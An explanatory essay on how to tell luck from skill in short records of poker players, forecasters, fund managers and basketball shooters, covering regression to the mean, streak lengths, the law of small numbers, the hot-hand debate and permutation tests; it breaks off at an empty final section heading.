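# Telling Luck from Skill in the Short Records of Players and Forecasters

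## What luck and skill mean in a short record

Results in poker, sport, investing and forecasting come partly from the person and partly from chance. Chance mostly averages out over a long enough record, but it can easily account for most of a short one. People who see a run of good or bad results still tend to credit or blame the person for nearly all of it. Probability theory has simple methods for separating skill from luck, but the answers are often counterintuitive.

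Suppose a poker player plays 10,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em online in a month, at tables where the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) is $2, and wins 500 big blinds, or $1,000. Suppose also that a forecaster finishes first of 300 in a contest to put probabilities on 100 future events. Both records look like stronger evidence than they are that the player is a long-run winner and that the forecaster is the best of the 300, or at least one of the best few.

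### Skill, luck and the true rate

*Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015), a study of 456 million player-hand records from a major online poker site, defines skill as anything other than chance that affects a player's performance. Similarly, skill here means whatever, other than chance, makes a person's expected results differ from other people's. It includes reading opponents well, patience, and a habit of playing only against weak players.

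The true rate is the average result a person would get over an endless record under the same conditions. Nobody can observe it directly. Luck is the difference between a person's actual result and the result expected from their true rate. The poker player won 500 big blinds over 10,000 hands. If the player's true rate is a win of 2 big blinds per 100 hands, the expected result is a win of 200, and the player was lucky by 300. If the true rate is a loss of 3 per 100 hands, the player was lucky by 800. The winnings are the same in both cases, so we cannot determine from them alone how lucky the player was. Luck in this sense is not a trait of the player, and it averages zero over an endless record.

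The forecaster's score splits up in a similar way. The contest scores each answer by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and the average over all questions is the Brier score. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, divides a contestant's total into the unpredictability of the events, the contestant's errors in estimating the probabilities, and chance variation that averages zero. The first part is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so only the estimation errors reflect skill. These errors have little effect on the score. On an event with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who says 50% should expect a score of 0.25, and one who says 60% should expect 0.26.

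Nearly every calculation about records also depends on whether outcomes are independent, meaning that if the true rate is known, one outcome does not help predict the next. When the true rate is unknown, a win does help, because it makes a high true rate a little more likely. Coin tosses are independent. Poker hands are roughly independent, but a player who gets angry after a big loss and starts playing badly breaks the assumption, and the bad stretch will then run longer than the standard formulas predict.

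### How quickly chance averages out

Variance measures how widely results scatter. It is the average squared distance between a result and the long-run mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true rate. For independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results.

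If a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its true rate is 0.5. Every toss differs from that rate by exactly 0.5, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. After 100 tosses, the standard error of the share of heads is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The share will be within 5 percentage points of one half about two times in three, and within 10 points about 95 times in 100. Halving the standard error to 0.025 takes four times as many tosses, or 400, and cutting it to a tenth, 0.005, takes a hundred times as many, or 10,000.

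The square root appears because the variances of independent results add. The variance of the total number of heads therefore grows in proportion to N, and its standard deviation in proportion to √N, so dividing by N to get an average leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√N. With more tosses, the typical gap between actual and expected heads grows, from 5 heads after 100 tosses to 50 after 10,000, even as the share of heads approaches one half.

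People judging by intuition mostly ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked undergraduates which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the 95 who answered, 53 thought the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the large hospital and the small one. The correct answer is the small one, which should have about 55 such days, compared with about 25 at the large one. The error comes from believing that even a small sample closely resembles the population it came from, a belief Tversky and Kahneman call the law of small numbers.

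Potter van Loon and colleagues compared poker players who had ranked in the best and worst 1% over one half-year, using random samples of the hands each group played in the next. The better group had a large advantage, 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, but was still behind in 29% of the comparisons over 1,000 hands and in 4% over 10,000. Those frequencies imply that one player's results have a standard deviation of roughly 85 big blinds per 100 hands. The player with the good month won 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 100 blocks of 100 hands, so the standard error of that rate is about 85/√100 = 8.5. A player who breaks even in the long run would do that well or better in more than one month out of four.

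Forecasting contests have the same problem on a different scale. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off on events that are really 50-50. The error worsens this forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. The standard error takes 100 questions to fall to 0.01, the size of the penalty. This forecaster therefore has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's contest on the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002. His rule of thumb requires about 0.02, so he concludes that the winner had "probably got lucky".

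### Regression to the mean

When results depend on both skill and luck, people picked for extreme results tend to be closer to average the next time. This is called regression to the mean.

Suppose 900 people take a test. A third have a true ability of 40 points, a third 50 and a third 60. Luck adds 10 points to each person's score, adds nothing or takes away 10, with equal chance. Everyone then takes an equivalent test. Their abilities stay the same, but luck is drawn again.

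| Score on the first test | Number of people | Their average true rate | Their average on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 200 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

To score 70, a person had to be both able and lucky. Their ability carries over to the second test, but on average their luck does not. Half of those who scored 60 are able people who had ordinary luck, and the other half are middling people who had good luck. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* gives the general reason. An observed score is a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, they must be related to the observed ones, so people with high scores are more likely to have had an error in their favour. The noisier the test, the further second scores tend to move towards the average.

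This does not narrow the spread of scores. About 100 people will score 70 on the second test, as on the first, but only about 33 of them will be the same people.

Real poker results behave like the invented test, only with far more noise. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked 36,570 players who had played at least 1,000 hands in a half-year. The top tenth had won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands and the bottom tenth had lost 36.1. In the following half-year, the hands played by the former top tenth brought in 5.1 per 100, and those of the former bottom tenth lost 5.9. About a sixth of the gap survived. In a game of pure chance none of it should have, so there is skill in the figures, but anyone who took the first half-year at face value would have overestimated the difference between the two groups sixfold. (These averages count every hand equally. If every player counts equally instead, both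 groups lose heavily in the second period, at 23.0 and 42.5 per 100. Some players run out of money after a bad start and stop, so their short losing runs never get diluted.)

People often mistake regression to the mean for something else. In the best-known case, reported by Tversky and Kahneman, flight instructors noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the instructor says. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) write in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists, too, still regularly offer causal explanations for patterns that regression to the mean produces.

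Running the comparison backwards is a useful check. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton found that the children of tall parents were on average shorter than their parents, and that the parents of tall children were on average shorter than their children. A cause such as a change in diet could explain one of these findings but hardly both. Similarly, in the table above, the people who scored 70 on the second test averaged 60 on the first, and the second test can't have caused that.

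### Two mistakes and what they cost

Someone judging a short record can mistake noise for skill or dismiss real skill as luck. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, describe both errors for an investor choosing a fund manager. Hiring an unskilled manager is a false positive, and passing over a skilled one is a false negative. The two errors can have quite different costs, and the cost of a false positive also varies, since one unskilled manager may fall slightly short while another loses a great deal.

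Mistaking luck for skill can also mislead people outside fund management. A backer who puts up the poker player's money in return for a share of the winnings can expect future results to reflect the player's true win rate, not last month's results. Other players who copy the winner's style may be copying mistakes that happened to pay. An official who gives extra weight to the contest winner's next forecast may prepare for the wrong event.

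In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) followed 3,400 plan sponsors (organisations that run pension and similar plans and hire outside firms to invest the money) from 1994 to 2003. The sponsors hired managers after large positive excess returns (returns above a benchmark), but those excess returns did not continue. The sponsors would have done no worse if they had kept the managers they fired. According to a summary by NAPA, a trade association for retirement-plan advisers, the new managers had an excess return of 11.55% over the three years before they were hired, against 2.03% for the managers they replaced. Over the next three years, the fired managers were ahead by 1.03%. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) studied $1.6 trillion of delegated money from 2002 to 2017 and found that the chosen firms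 went on to do significantly worse than the firms the sponsors could have chosen but did not.

Assuming that every result is luck until someone proves otherwise also leads to mistakes. Harvey and Liu find that existing methods for evaluating managers lack the power to detect those who outperform. Suppose the poker player's true rate is a win of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and a sceptic demands a result two standard errors above zero, which over a month of 10,000 hands means 17 per 100. The player would pass this test in about 8% of months. The sceptic would turn the player away in the other 92%, and the player, if equally sceptical, might give up a profitable game. This mistake is harder to notice than mistaking luck for skill, because nobody records the good people they failed to hire.

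### A record is evidence, to be weighed with what was known before

Asking how much the record should change the opinion one would have held without it is better than believing the record or ignoring it.

Tversky and Kahneman give an example with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. The second person's longer record is better evidence that the urn is mostly red, though most people feel the first is, because 80% is more than 60%. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many more red balls than white were drawn. Starting from even odds, the first person's surplus of 3 gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second's surplus of 4 gives 16 to 1.

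Those odds assume that the two kinds of urn were equally likely at the start. If only one urn in 21 were mostly red, the odds after the 12-and-8 draw would be 16 to 20, slightly against a mostly red urn. People tend to ignore these starting odds. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, subjects read personality sketches of people from a group of 100 professionals and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Their answers were essentially the same whether they had been told that the group held 70 engineers or 30.

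The same arithmetic applies to the poker player. Suppose, for simplicity, that one regular player in four wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands in the long run and the other three lose 5. A month like this one is about twice as likely from a winner as from a loser, so it raises the odds that the player is a winner from 1:3 to 2:3, or from a probability of 25% to 40%. A backer should still expect to lose money by staking the player, but the month is a fairly good reason to watch for another. A second month like the first would raise the probability to 57%. Estimating the player's long-run rate, rather than choosing between two possible rates, requires a similar correction towards the group average, known as shrinkage.

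The size of the field is part of what we know before seeing a forecaster's results. Aldous simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions, with abilities spread evenly from perfect accuracy to a typical error of 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. The result was less extreme when even the best entrants were typically off by 5 points or more. Better forecasters then won more often, though still less often than one might guess. Aldous also assumed that entrants make their errors independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and lean the same way. Still, the winner of a large contest is clearly not necessarily its best forecaster.

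The first step in judging any record is to ask what chance alone would have produced. The next is to ask whether a streak within it means anything, whether the decisions behind it were sound, and how much the activity rewards skill. Only then can one judge whether the record is long enough and correct for how the person came to be noticed. One's own results need the same treatment and are usually the hardest to judge fairly.

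## Work out what chance alone would produce

Independent outcomes are streakier than most people expect. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least one run of five or more alike is about 46%, and the chance of a run of five or more heads is 25%. So if 20 people each guess on 20 even-money bets, on average about five of them will win five in a row at some point.

### How long the runs should be

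To get the 46%, we mark each toss after the first S if it matches the toss before it and D if it differs. Twenty tosses give a string of 19 letters, and all 2¹⁹ = 524,288 strings are equally likely. A run of five identical tosses appears as SSSS, so we need to count the strings that never contain SSSS.

Any such string of four or more letters ends in D, DS, DSS or DSSS. Cutting off that ending leaves a shorter string that also lacks SSSS, so the count for each length is the sum of the counts for the four lengths before it. Strings of zero, one, two and three letters can't contain SSSS, so the counts begin 1, 2, 4, 8. The next are 15, 29 and 56, and the count for 19 letters is 283,953. That is 54.2% of all the strings, and the other 45.8% correspond to records with a run of five or more. The same method gives 77% for a run of at least four and 24% for at least six.

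For longer records a rough formula is enough. The longest run in n tosses is about log₂ n, which is between 4 and 5 for 20 tosses, between 7 and 8 for 200, and about 10 for 1,000. A run of at least k identical results starts at a given toss if that toss differs from the one before and the next k − 1 match it, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. There will therefore be about n/2ᵏ such runs in n tosses, and the longest run is roughly the length k at which this number falls to one.

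If someone has probability p of succeeding on each of n independent attempts, the expected number of runs of at least k successes is about n(1 − p)pᵏ, and the longest run is about log(n(1 − p))/log(1/p) successes long. A tennis player who wins 60% of matches, with independent results, should expect a winning streak of about seven in 100 matches, and a losing streak of four or five.

Real coins behave this way too. *Your Brain Looks for 'Winning Streaks' Everywhere*, in Scientific American, reports 51 tosses. They include six tails in a row, which is what the formula gives for 51 tosses, and a stretch with one head in nine tosses, followed soon after by one with six heads in seven. A manager who saw the same pattern in a salesperson's calls would probably want to know what had changed.

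### Why a fair game can look like good form

Players and traders often follow their results as a running total, which misleads people even more than runs do. Suppose two people bet $1 on every toss of a fair coin. Each person's total is a random walk, which goes up or down by a dollar with equal chance. An even split is the least likely division of the lead, though it seems natural to expect each person to be ahead about half the time.

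The exact chance that a given player leads for 2k of 2n tosses is the chance that the two players are level after 2k tosses multiplied by the chance that they are level after 2n − 2k. Each toss counts for whoever is ahead just before or just after it. The players are always level at the start, and the chance that they are level is 24.6% after 10 tosses and 17.6% after 20. In a game of 20 tosses, the chance that a given player leads for exactly 10 is therefore 24.6% × 24.6%, or 6%, and the chance that this player leads for all 20 is 1 × 17.6%, or 17.6%. The other player has the same chance of leading for all 20, so in 35% of games one of them is never behind.

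When two players repeatedly toss a fair coin, the chance that a given player leads for at most a fraction x of the time approaches (2/π) arcsin √x as the game gets longer. This is the arcsine law. If they toss once a day for a year, there is one chance in five that one of them will lead for all but about nine days, and two chances in five that one will lead for at least nine tenths of the year.

Leads persist because nothing pulls the total back to zero. A player who is $10 ahead after 100 tosses should expect to be $10 ahead after 200. Ties also become rarer as the game goes on, with about 7 in the first 100 tosses but only about 79 in the first 10,000.

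The arcsine law holds for any long series of independent results that average zero, so a trader with no skill can easily be in profit for nearly a whole year. The timing of the running total's peak follows the same law. In about four records out of ten, the peak falls in the first or last tenth, so the trader seems to have lost their touch or to be steadily improving. With a real edge, the total tends to rise, but a short record from someone with a small edge still looks much like one produced by chance.

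### The law of small numbers

People misjudge runs and totals because they believe in the law of small numbers, the same belief that misled them about the two hospitals. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, tested 84 psychologists at professional meetings for this belief. They described an experiment on 20 subjects that gave a statistically significant result, z = 2.23. Chance alone would produce a z at least this far from zero about one time in 40. They then asked how likely a separate group of 10 subjects was to also give a significant result.

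The median answer was an 85% chance that the second test would succeed. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked in the first experiment, halving the number of subjects divides the expected z by √2, to 1.58. The second test requires 1.645, so it will fail slightly more often than it succeeds. If luck inflated the first result, the chance of success is lower still.

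Another question concerned a doctoral student who found a striking effect in 40 animals, repeated the study on 20 more, and got a weaker, non-significant effect in the same direction. The most common advice, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, though chance alone could easily have produced it. Tversky and Kahneman call such a search "an exercise in explaining noise", and people do much the same when they ask why last month's best salesperson did only moderately well this month.

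The belief also makes people think that chance corrects itself. Suppose the average IQ of a city's eighth graders is known to be 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 scores 150. The other 49 should still average 100, which dilutes the first score but does not cancel it, so the expected average for the sample is 101. Many people say 100, as if the later children would make up for the first. The economist Matthew Rabin reports a later test on 22 people in which 13 said 100 and only 3 said 101 (*Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, a 2000 working paper published in 2002).

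The 1971 article gives few details of its method. In 2023, Peer Community In, a platform where researchers review study plans before anyone carries them out, accepted in principle Hong and Feldman's plan to replicate it. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin also found this belief in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (2017), where participants had incentives to answer well but still overestimated how often short sequences resemble the population.

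### What people think randomness looks like

When people invent a series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often. A 1991 review by Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar put the usual switching rate at about 60%, against 50% for a real coin, and found a similar rate in the sequences people picked as random-looking from a set.

Rabin derived repetition rates from experiments in which Rapoport and Budescu asked people for 150 imaginary tosses or card draws. People repeated the last outcome 46% of the time after a single head or tail, 38% after two in a row, and 30% after three or more. At those rates, only about one in seven invented sequences of 20 tosses would contain a run of five, while nearly half of real ones do. About 70% of the subjects switched too much, about 15% switched too little, and the rest showed no consistent pattern.

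People who expect random results to alternate more often than they do see patterns in ordinary chance. An example in Scientific American compares two basketball players who each made 11 of 21 shots. One player's record switches between hits and misses 14 times out of a possible 20, and the other's switches 10 times. Most people think the first record looks more random, but the second is closer to what coin flips would produce.

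Incentives reduce people's tendency to switch too often. Rapoport and Budescu also had people play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, so both players do better by being unpredictable. People switched 52% or 53% of the time in this game, down from 58% or 59%. Walker and Wooders found that even tennis players in Wimbledon semi-finals and finals switched their serve between left and right slightly too often.

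Someone in these experiments who guesses tails after four heads may not believe that tails is more likely, since all guesses about a fair coin are equally good. Gold and Hester, whose experiment Rabin describes, tested the belief more directly. They told students the results of tossing a coin with one red and one black side, and the last four results were all red. Each student then chose between a guaranteed 70 points and a gamble that gave 100 if the right colour came up next.

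Of the 29 students who needed red, 24 took the certain points, compared with only 8 of the 30 who needed black. The students evidently thought black was due. The gap was narrower among other students who had to wait 24 minutes before the next toss: 18 of the 32 who needed red took the certain points, as did 13 of the 29 who needed black. It was as if they thought the coin was less likely to even things out after a rest.

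The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run makes the opposite outcome more likely, and it affects real bets. Clotfelter and Cook followed 52 winning three-digit numbers in Maryland's lottery. Betting on a number typically fell by about a third within three days of its winning and took about three months to recover. Because Maryland paid fixed prizes, avoiding recent winners did not reduce players' expected winnings.

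In New Jersey, winners shared a pot, so unpopular numbers paid more. Terrell found that numbers that won again within a week paid an average of $349, compared with $260 for winners that had not come up in the previous eight weeks. The first group had only eight winners, but the payout generally declined as the time between wins grew. At odds of 1 in 1,000, a 50-cent ticket was worth about 35 cents on a recent winner and about 26 cents on a number that had not won in eight weeks.

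### How one mistaken belief produces two opposite errors

People also make what looks like the opposite mistake and expect a successful person to go on succeeding, a belief known as the hot hand. Rabin showed how the law of small numbers can produce both mistakes. He imagines a person called Freddy who reasons correctly from evidence, except that he thinks of results as balls drawn from a small urn, with the first ball left out when the second is drawn.

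An urn with two heads and two tails represents a fair coin. After a head, one head and two tails remain, so Freddy commits the gambler's fallacy and puts the chance of another head at 1/3 instead of 1/2. The effect is stronger when the urn is smaller. Rabin refills the urn after every second draw, an artificial rule that keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose Freddy is judging financial analysts whose skill he does not know. He thinks an average analyst, who succeeds half the time, has a 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 chance of two good years in a row, but the true chance is 1/4. He therefore takes a streak as stronger evidence of talent than it is.

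Freddy also sees differences in skill that don't exist. Suppose every analyst is average, and he sees two years of results from each of a great many. A quarter of them succeed in both years, but he expected only a sixth to do so. If he thinks some analysts always succeed and others always fail, he can explain the surplus only by concluding that one in eight always succeeds and one in eight always fails. Customers who reason like this will pay for expertise the analysts don't have.

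An example from Rabin shows both errors. One analyst in seven always succeeds, one in seven always fails, and the rest succeed half the time. Freddy has seen four results from each of many analysts and believes that 17% always succeed and 17% always fail, each slightly more than the true 14%. He then watches a new analyst.

| Successes so far, with no failures | Correct chance of another success | Freddy's estimate |
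|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 81% | 84% |

After one success, Freddy thinks there is a 34% chance that the analyst always succeeds. He expects an average analyst's luck to turn, and gives one a 1/3 chance of another success. His overall estimate is therefore 0.34 + 0.66 × 1/3, or 56%, which is too low. After two successes, he thinks there is a 61% chance that the analyst always succeeds, because he considers two in a row so unlikely for an average one. His urn is also full again, so he gives an average analyst a 1/2 chance of another success. His estimate is now 0.61 + 0.39 × 1/2, or 80%, which is too high. After three, he again expects an average analyst's luck to turn, but he is so convinced of this analyst's talent that his estimate is still too high.

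In this model each analyst's skill is fixed. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, drop the urn and let the believer think that skill can change. Their example is a fund run by a team of managers, where each period's return is the managers' average ability plus luck. Ability carries over from one period to the next to a degree ρ, between 0 and 1, which is lower when managers leave more often. In the simplest case, ability never actually changes and luck is independent from period to period.

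The believer's only mistake is to think that luck reverses. If the same managers stay, he expects this period's luck to be new luck minus α times last period's luck, minus αδ times the luck of the period before, minus αδ² times the luck of the period before that, and so on. From the invented coin sequences, Rabin and Vayanos estimate that α is about 0.2 and δ about 0.7, so after a fund has had 10 points of good luck, the believer expects 2 points of bad luck in the next period.

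Luck does not reverse in this way, so the believer sees more streaks than he expected. Because he never doubts that luck reverses, he attributes the extra streaks to ability and comes to think that managers differ more, and change more often, than they do. After a good return, he now expects bad luck soon but also suspects that better managers have arrived.

The first effect is stronger after a single good return, but it fades faster. With these values of α and δ, it roughly halves relative to the second each period. In a long streak, most of the good returns are some way back, so the second effect, the suspicion of better managers, outweighs the first and he expects the streak to continue.

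He forecasts wrongly because he knows that managers stay for more than one period, and so he expects their luck to even out. If he could suppose that new managers arrived every period, he would have no reason to expect this, and he would forecast correctly. When he knows that a coin is fair, he cannot explain a streak by a change in ability, so he commits only the gambler's fallacy.

Rabin acknowledges a weakness in both models. If Freddy gave any weight to the possibility that results are independent, enough evidence would convince him that they are. Rabin replies that spotting the mistake can be as hard as avoiding it, and that experienced people still make it.

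Some direct evidence supports a shift from one error to the other. In a 1961 experiment, Edwards had air force trainees predict a series of 1,000 signals without knowing how it was generated. He reported the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 predictions and the opposite in the last 600. Rabin doubts that the early predictions show the fallacy, but he and Vayanos regard the later ones as suggestive evidence that people who see more long streaks than they expected come to believe in a hot hand.

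### When people expect reversal and when continuation

Casino gamblers make both errors at once, expecting roulette colours to even out and their own success to continue. Croson and Sundali, whose study Rabin and Vayanos cite, found that gamblers avoided a colour that had come up often in recent spins but raised their bets after winning.

Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, point out that earlier comparisons of machines and people usually paired coins or roulette wheels, whose odds are well known, with human performers whose success rate nobody knew. A tendency to expect reversal from machines and continuation from people could therefore come from either difference. In six experiments, they showed participants sequences of eight outcomes from a chance device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market, and varied separately what participants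 knew about the underlying rate.

Participants usually expected a streak to continue, and the longer the streak, the more strongly they expected it. They leaned towards reversal only when the results came from a chance device with a known, fixed rate of 50%, and they did so more when they had to pick an outcome than when they gave a probability. Knowing the rate therefore matters at least as much as whether a person or a machine produced the results.

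Expecting some continuation from a performer of unknown skill is correct. Even the correct column in the table above rises from 64% to 81%. Expecting more continuation than the evidence supports is a mistake, but it is hard to show that people make it. Basketball is where the belief in a hot hand is best known. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, conclude that settling the matter there will take larger sets of shots and better measurements of what people believe.

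## Test whether a streak is more than chance

Basketball players, coaches and fans have long believed that a shooter who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. For about thirty years, psychologists and economists cited this belief as a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance. Then two economists found a mistake in the calculation behind that conclusion. The same mistake is easy to make with any record of wins and losses, but a simple test avoids it.

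Ritzwoller and Romano separate three questions that arguments about the hot hand often confuse: whether anyone's chance of success really rises after a run of successes, how much it rises and for how many people, and whether people overestimate the rise. The rise could be real and still be overestimated. Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, gives the example of a star who makes 45% of long shots in general and 50% after making two in a row, while fans expect 60%.

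### The 1985 study

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, asked 100 fans at Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots right after a hit and 42% right after a miss. They expected a player who makes 70% of free throws, which are unguarded shots that often come in pairs, to make 74% of second throws after making the first and 66% after missing it.

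The three psychologists then looked for the effect in professional games. Over 48 home games, nine Philadelphia 76ers shot slightly worse after several hits than at other times. For nine Boston Celtics, the result of a first free throw did not help predict the second.

Shots in games are hard to interpret, because defenders guard a scorer more closely and a confident player may try more difficult shots. The main test was therefore an experiment with 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's teams. Each player shot from a distance at which they made about half their attempts, and moved to a new spot after every shot. All but three took 100 shots, and the money they received depended on the results.

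The players made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. If shooting were random, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that a player's shots resemble coin tosses and that belief in the hot hand is a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They attributed the belief to the law of small numbers, and if fans do mistake ordinary runs for good form, watching more basketball will not correct them.

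### The flaw in the calculation

The 1985 comparison assumed that a player whose chance of a hit never changes should, on average, do equally well after three hits and after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this is wrong for any record of limited length. Suppose we toss a fair coin three times, which gives eight equally likely records. In each record, we look at the tosses that come straight after a head and work out what share of them are heads.

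| Record | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six records have at least one toss to note. Their average share of heads is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, though the coin is fair.

Across all the records in the table, eight tosses follow a head, and four of them are heads, as expected from a coin with no memory. But the four heads fall in only three records, while the four tails fall in four. Averaging the share of heads record by record gives the two heads in HHH together the same weight as the single tail in THT, so the average comes out below one half. The same bias affects someone with only one record, because the share they should expect is the average over all the records that chance could have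 given them.

Longer streaks have a further effect. If a player makes three shots in a row and then a fourth, the fifth shot also follows three hits, so it counts too. If the fourth shot misses, none of the next three shots can count. Records in which streaks end quickly therefore contain fewer shots that count, and each has more influence on the record's share of hits. Since a streak ends with a miss, this gives misses too much weight.

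For streaks of one, we can work out the size of the bias by hand. Suppose a player made 50 of 100 shots. If we set aside any one hit, the other 99 shots include 49 hits, so the chance that the next shot was also a hit is 49/99. For a shot that follows a miss, the chance is 50/99. Even with no hot hand, the player should appear to do about 1 percentage point worse after a hit than after a miss.

The bias grows quickly with the length of the streak. Ritzwoller and Romano measured it by simulating 100,000 records of 100 tosses of a fair coin. They also worked out that the standard error of the difference is about √(2ᵏ⁻¹/n) for streaks of length k in a record of n results.

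| Length of streak | Average difference between success rates after hits and after misses, with no hot hand | Standard error for one record of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 point | 10 points |
| 2 | −3 points | 14 points |
| 3 | −8 points | 20 points |
| 4 | −18 points | 28 points |

Shorter records have a larger bias. With 40 shots and streaks of three, the average difference is about −20 points.

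Someone could exploit this bias to look skilled. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a predictor who is judged by the share of correct calls over a period such as three months of daily price movements. If the movements are random and the predictor can choose when to make a call, predicting a reversal after every streak gives an expected success rate above chance. They also describe a lottery ticket that costs $5. The seller tosses a coin four times and notes each toss that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the noted tosses are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no toss follows a head, the seller starts again. Of the ten equally likely sequences that settle the bet, four win, so the ticket is worth only $4.

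### The corrected result

A player who takes 100 shots with a 50% chance of making each should shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did about 4 points better, 12 points above what chance would give. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures player by player, using each person's own hit rate and number of shots. The average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players with a measurable difference (one other never made three in a row), 19 did better after hits, when chance would give about half. The 13-point difference is large, slightly more than the 12 points that separated the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from the median one in the 2015–16 season.

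The estimate depends on what counts as a streak. It is 5.4 points (standard error 3) for streaks of two and 10 points (standard error 6.9) for streaks of four.

Other experiments had the same flaw. Avugos and colleagues closely replicated the Cornell study with Olympian players, who took 40 shots each and shot about 2 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. With the correction, they shot about 18 points better after three hits. An earlier analysis of four years of the NBA's three-point contest had found no evidence of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of results and found a corrected difference of 8 percentage points in favour of the hot hand among the 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots. The result was significant at the 5% level for 8 of the 33, when chance would produce one or two.

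### How to test a record

Miller and Sanjurjo checked their correction with a permutation test, which compares a record with shuffled copies of itself. If a person's probability of success never changes and the results are independent, every ordering of the same wins and losses is equally likely, so the shuffled copies show what chance would have produced.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the idea to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague said they could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would sort them all correctly one time in 70.

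To test a record for streaks:

1. Choose a measure of streakiness before looking at the order of the results. A common one is the success rate after three or more wins in a row, minus the success rate after three or more losses in a row. The length of the longest winning run will also do.
2. Calculate the measure for the real record.
3. Shuffle the results at random and calculate the measure again. Do this 9,999 times. If the measure does not exist for a shuffled record, for example because it has no run of three losses, discard that shuffle and draw another.
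4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real record, add one for the real record itself, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value, the chance of a score at least this high if the order is random.
5. To estimate the size of the effect, subtract the average score of the shuffles from the real score.

The shuffled records have the same bias as the real one, so the comparison is fair without further correction. Ritzwoller and Romano proved that permutation tests are the only tests for this purpose whose false-alarm rate exactly equals the chosen rate, however short the record.

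You can calculate the p-value for a very short record by hand. Suppose a poker player wins six of ten sessions, including five in a row. There are 210 ways to order six wins and four losses. The four losses leave five gaps, counting the two ends, in which wins can fall. All six wins can fall in the same gap, which gives 5 orderings. A run of exactly five can fall in one gap and the other win in a different one, which gives 5 × 4 = 20. So 25 of the 210 orderings have a winning run of at least five, and the p-value is 12%. If all six wins had come in a row, the p-value would have been 5/210, or 2.4%.

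The same method works for dollar amounts. The player could shuffle the session results and measure, for instance, how closely each result resembles the one before.

A low p-value is evidence that the order is not random, but it does not explain why. The poker player may have found weaker opponents for a week, or played badly for several sessions after a large loss. If we know when conditions changed, we can shuffle the results only within periods of similar conditions. Ritzwoller and Romano similarly shuffle each shooter's shots separately when they test a group, so that differences in ability do not look like streaks. Testing many people also requires a stricter threshold, since a few will look streaky by chance.

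### What the experiments could detect

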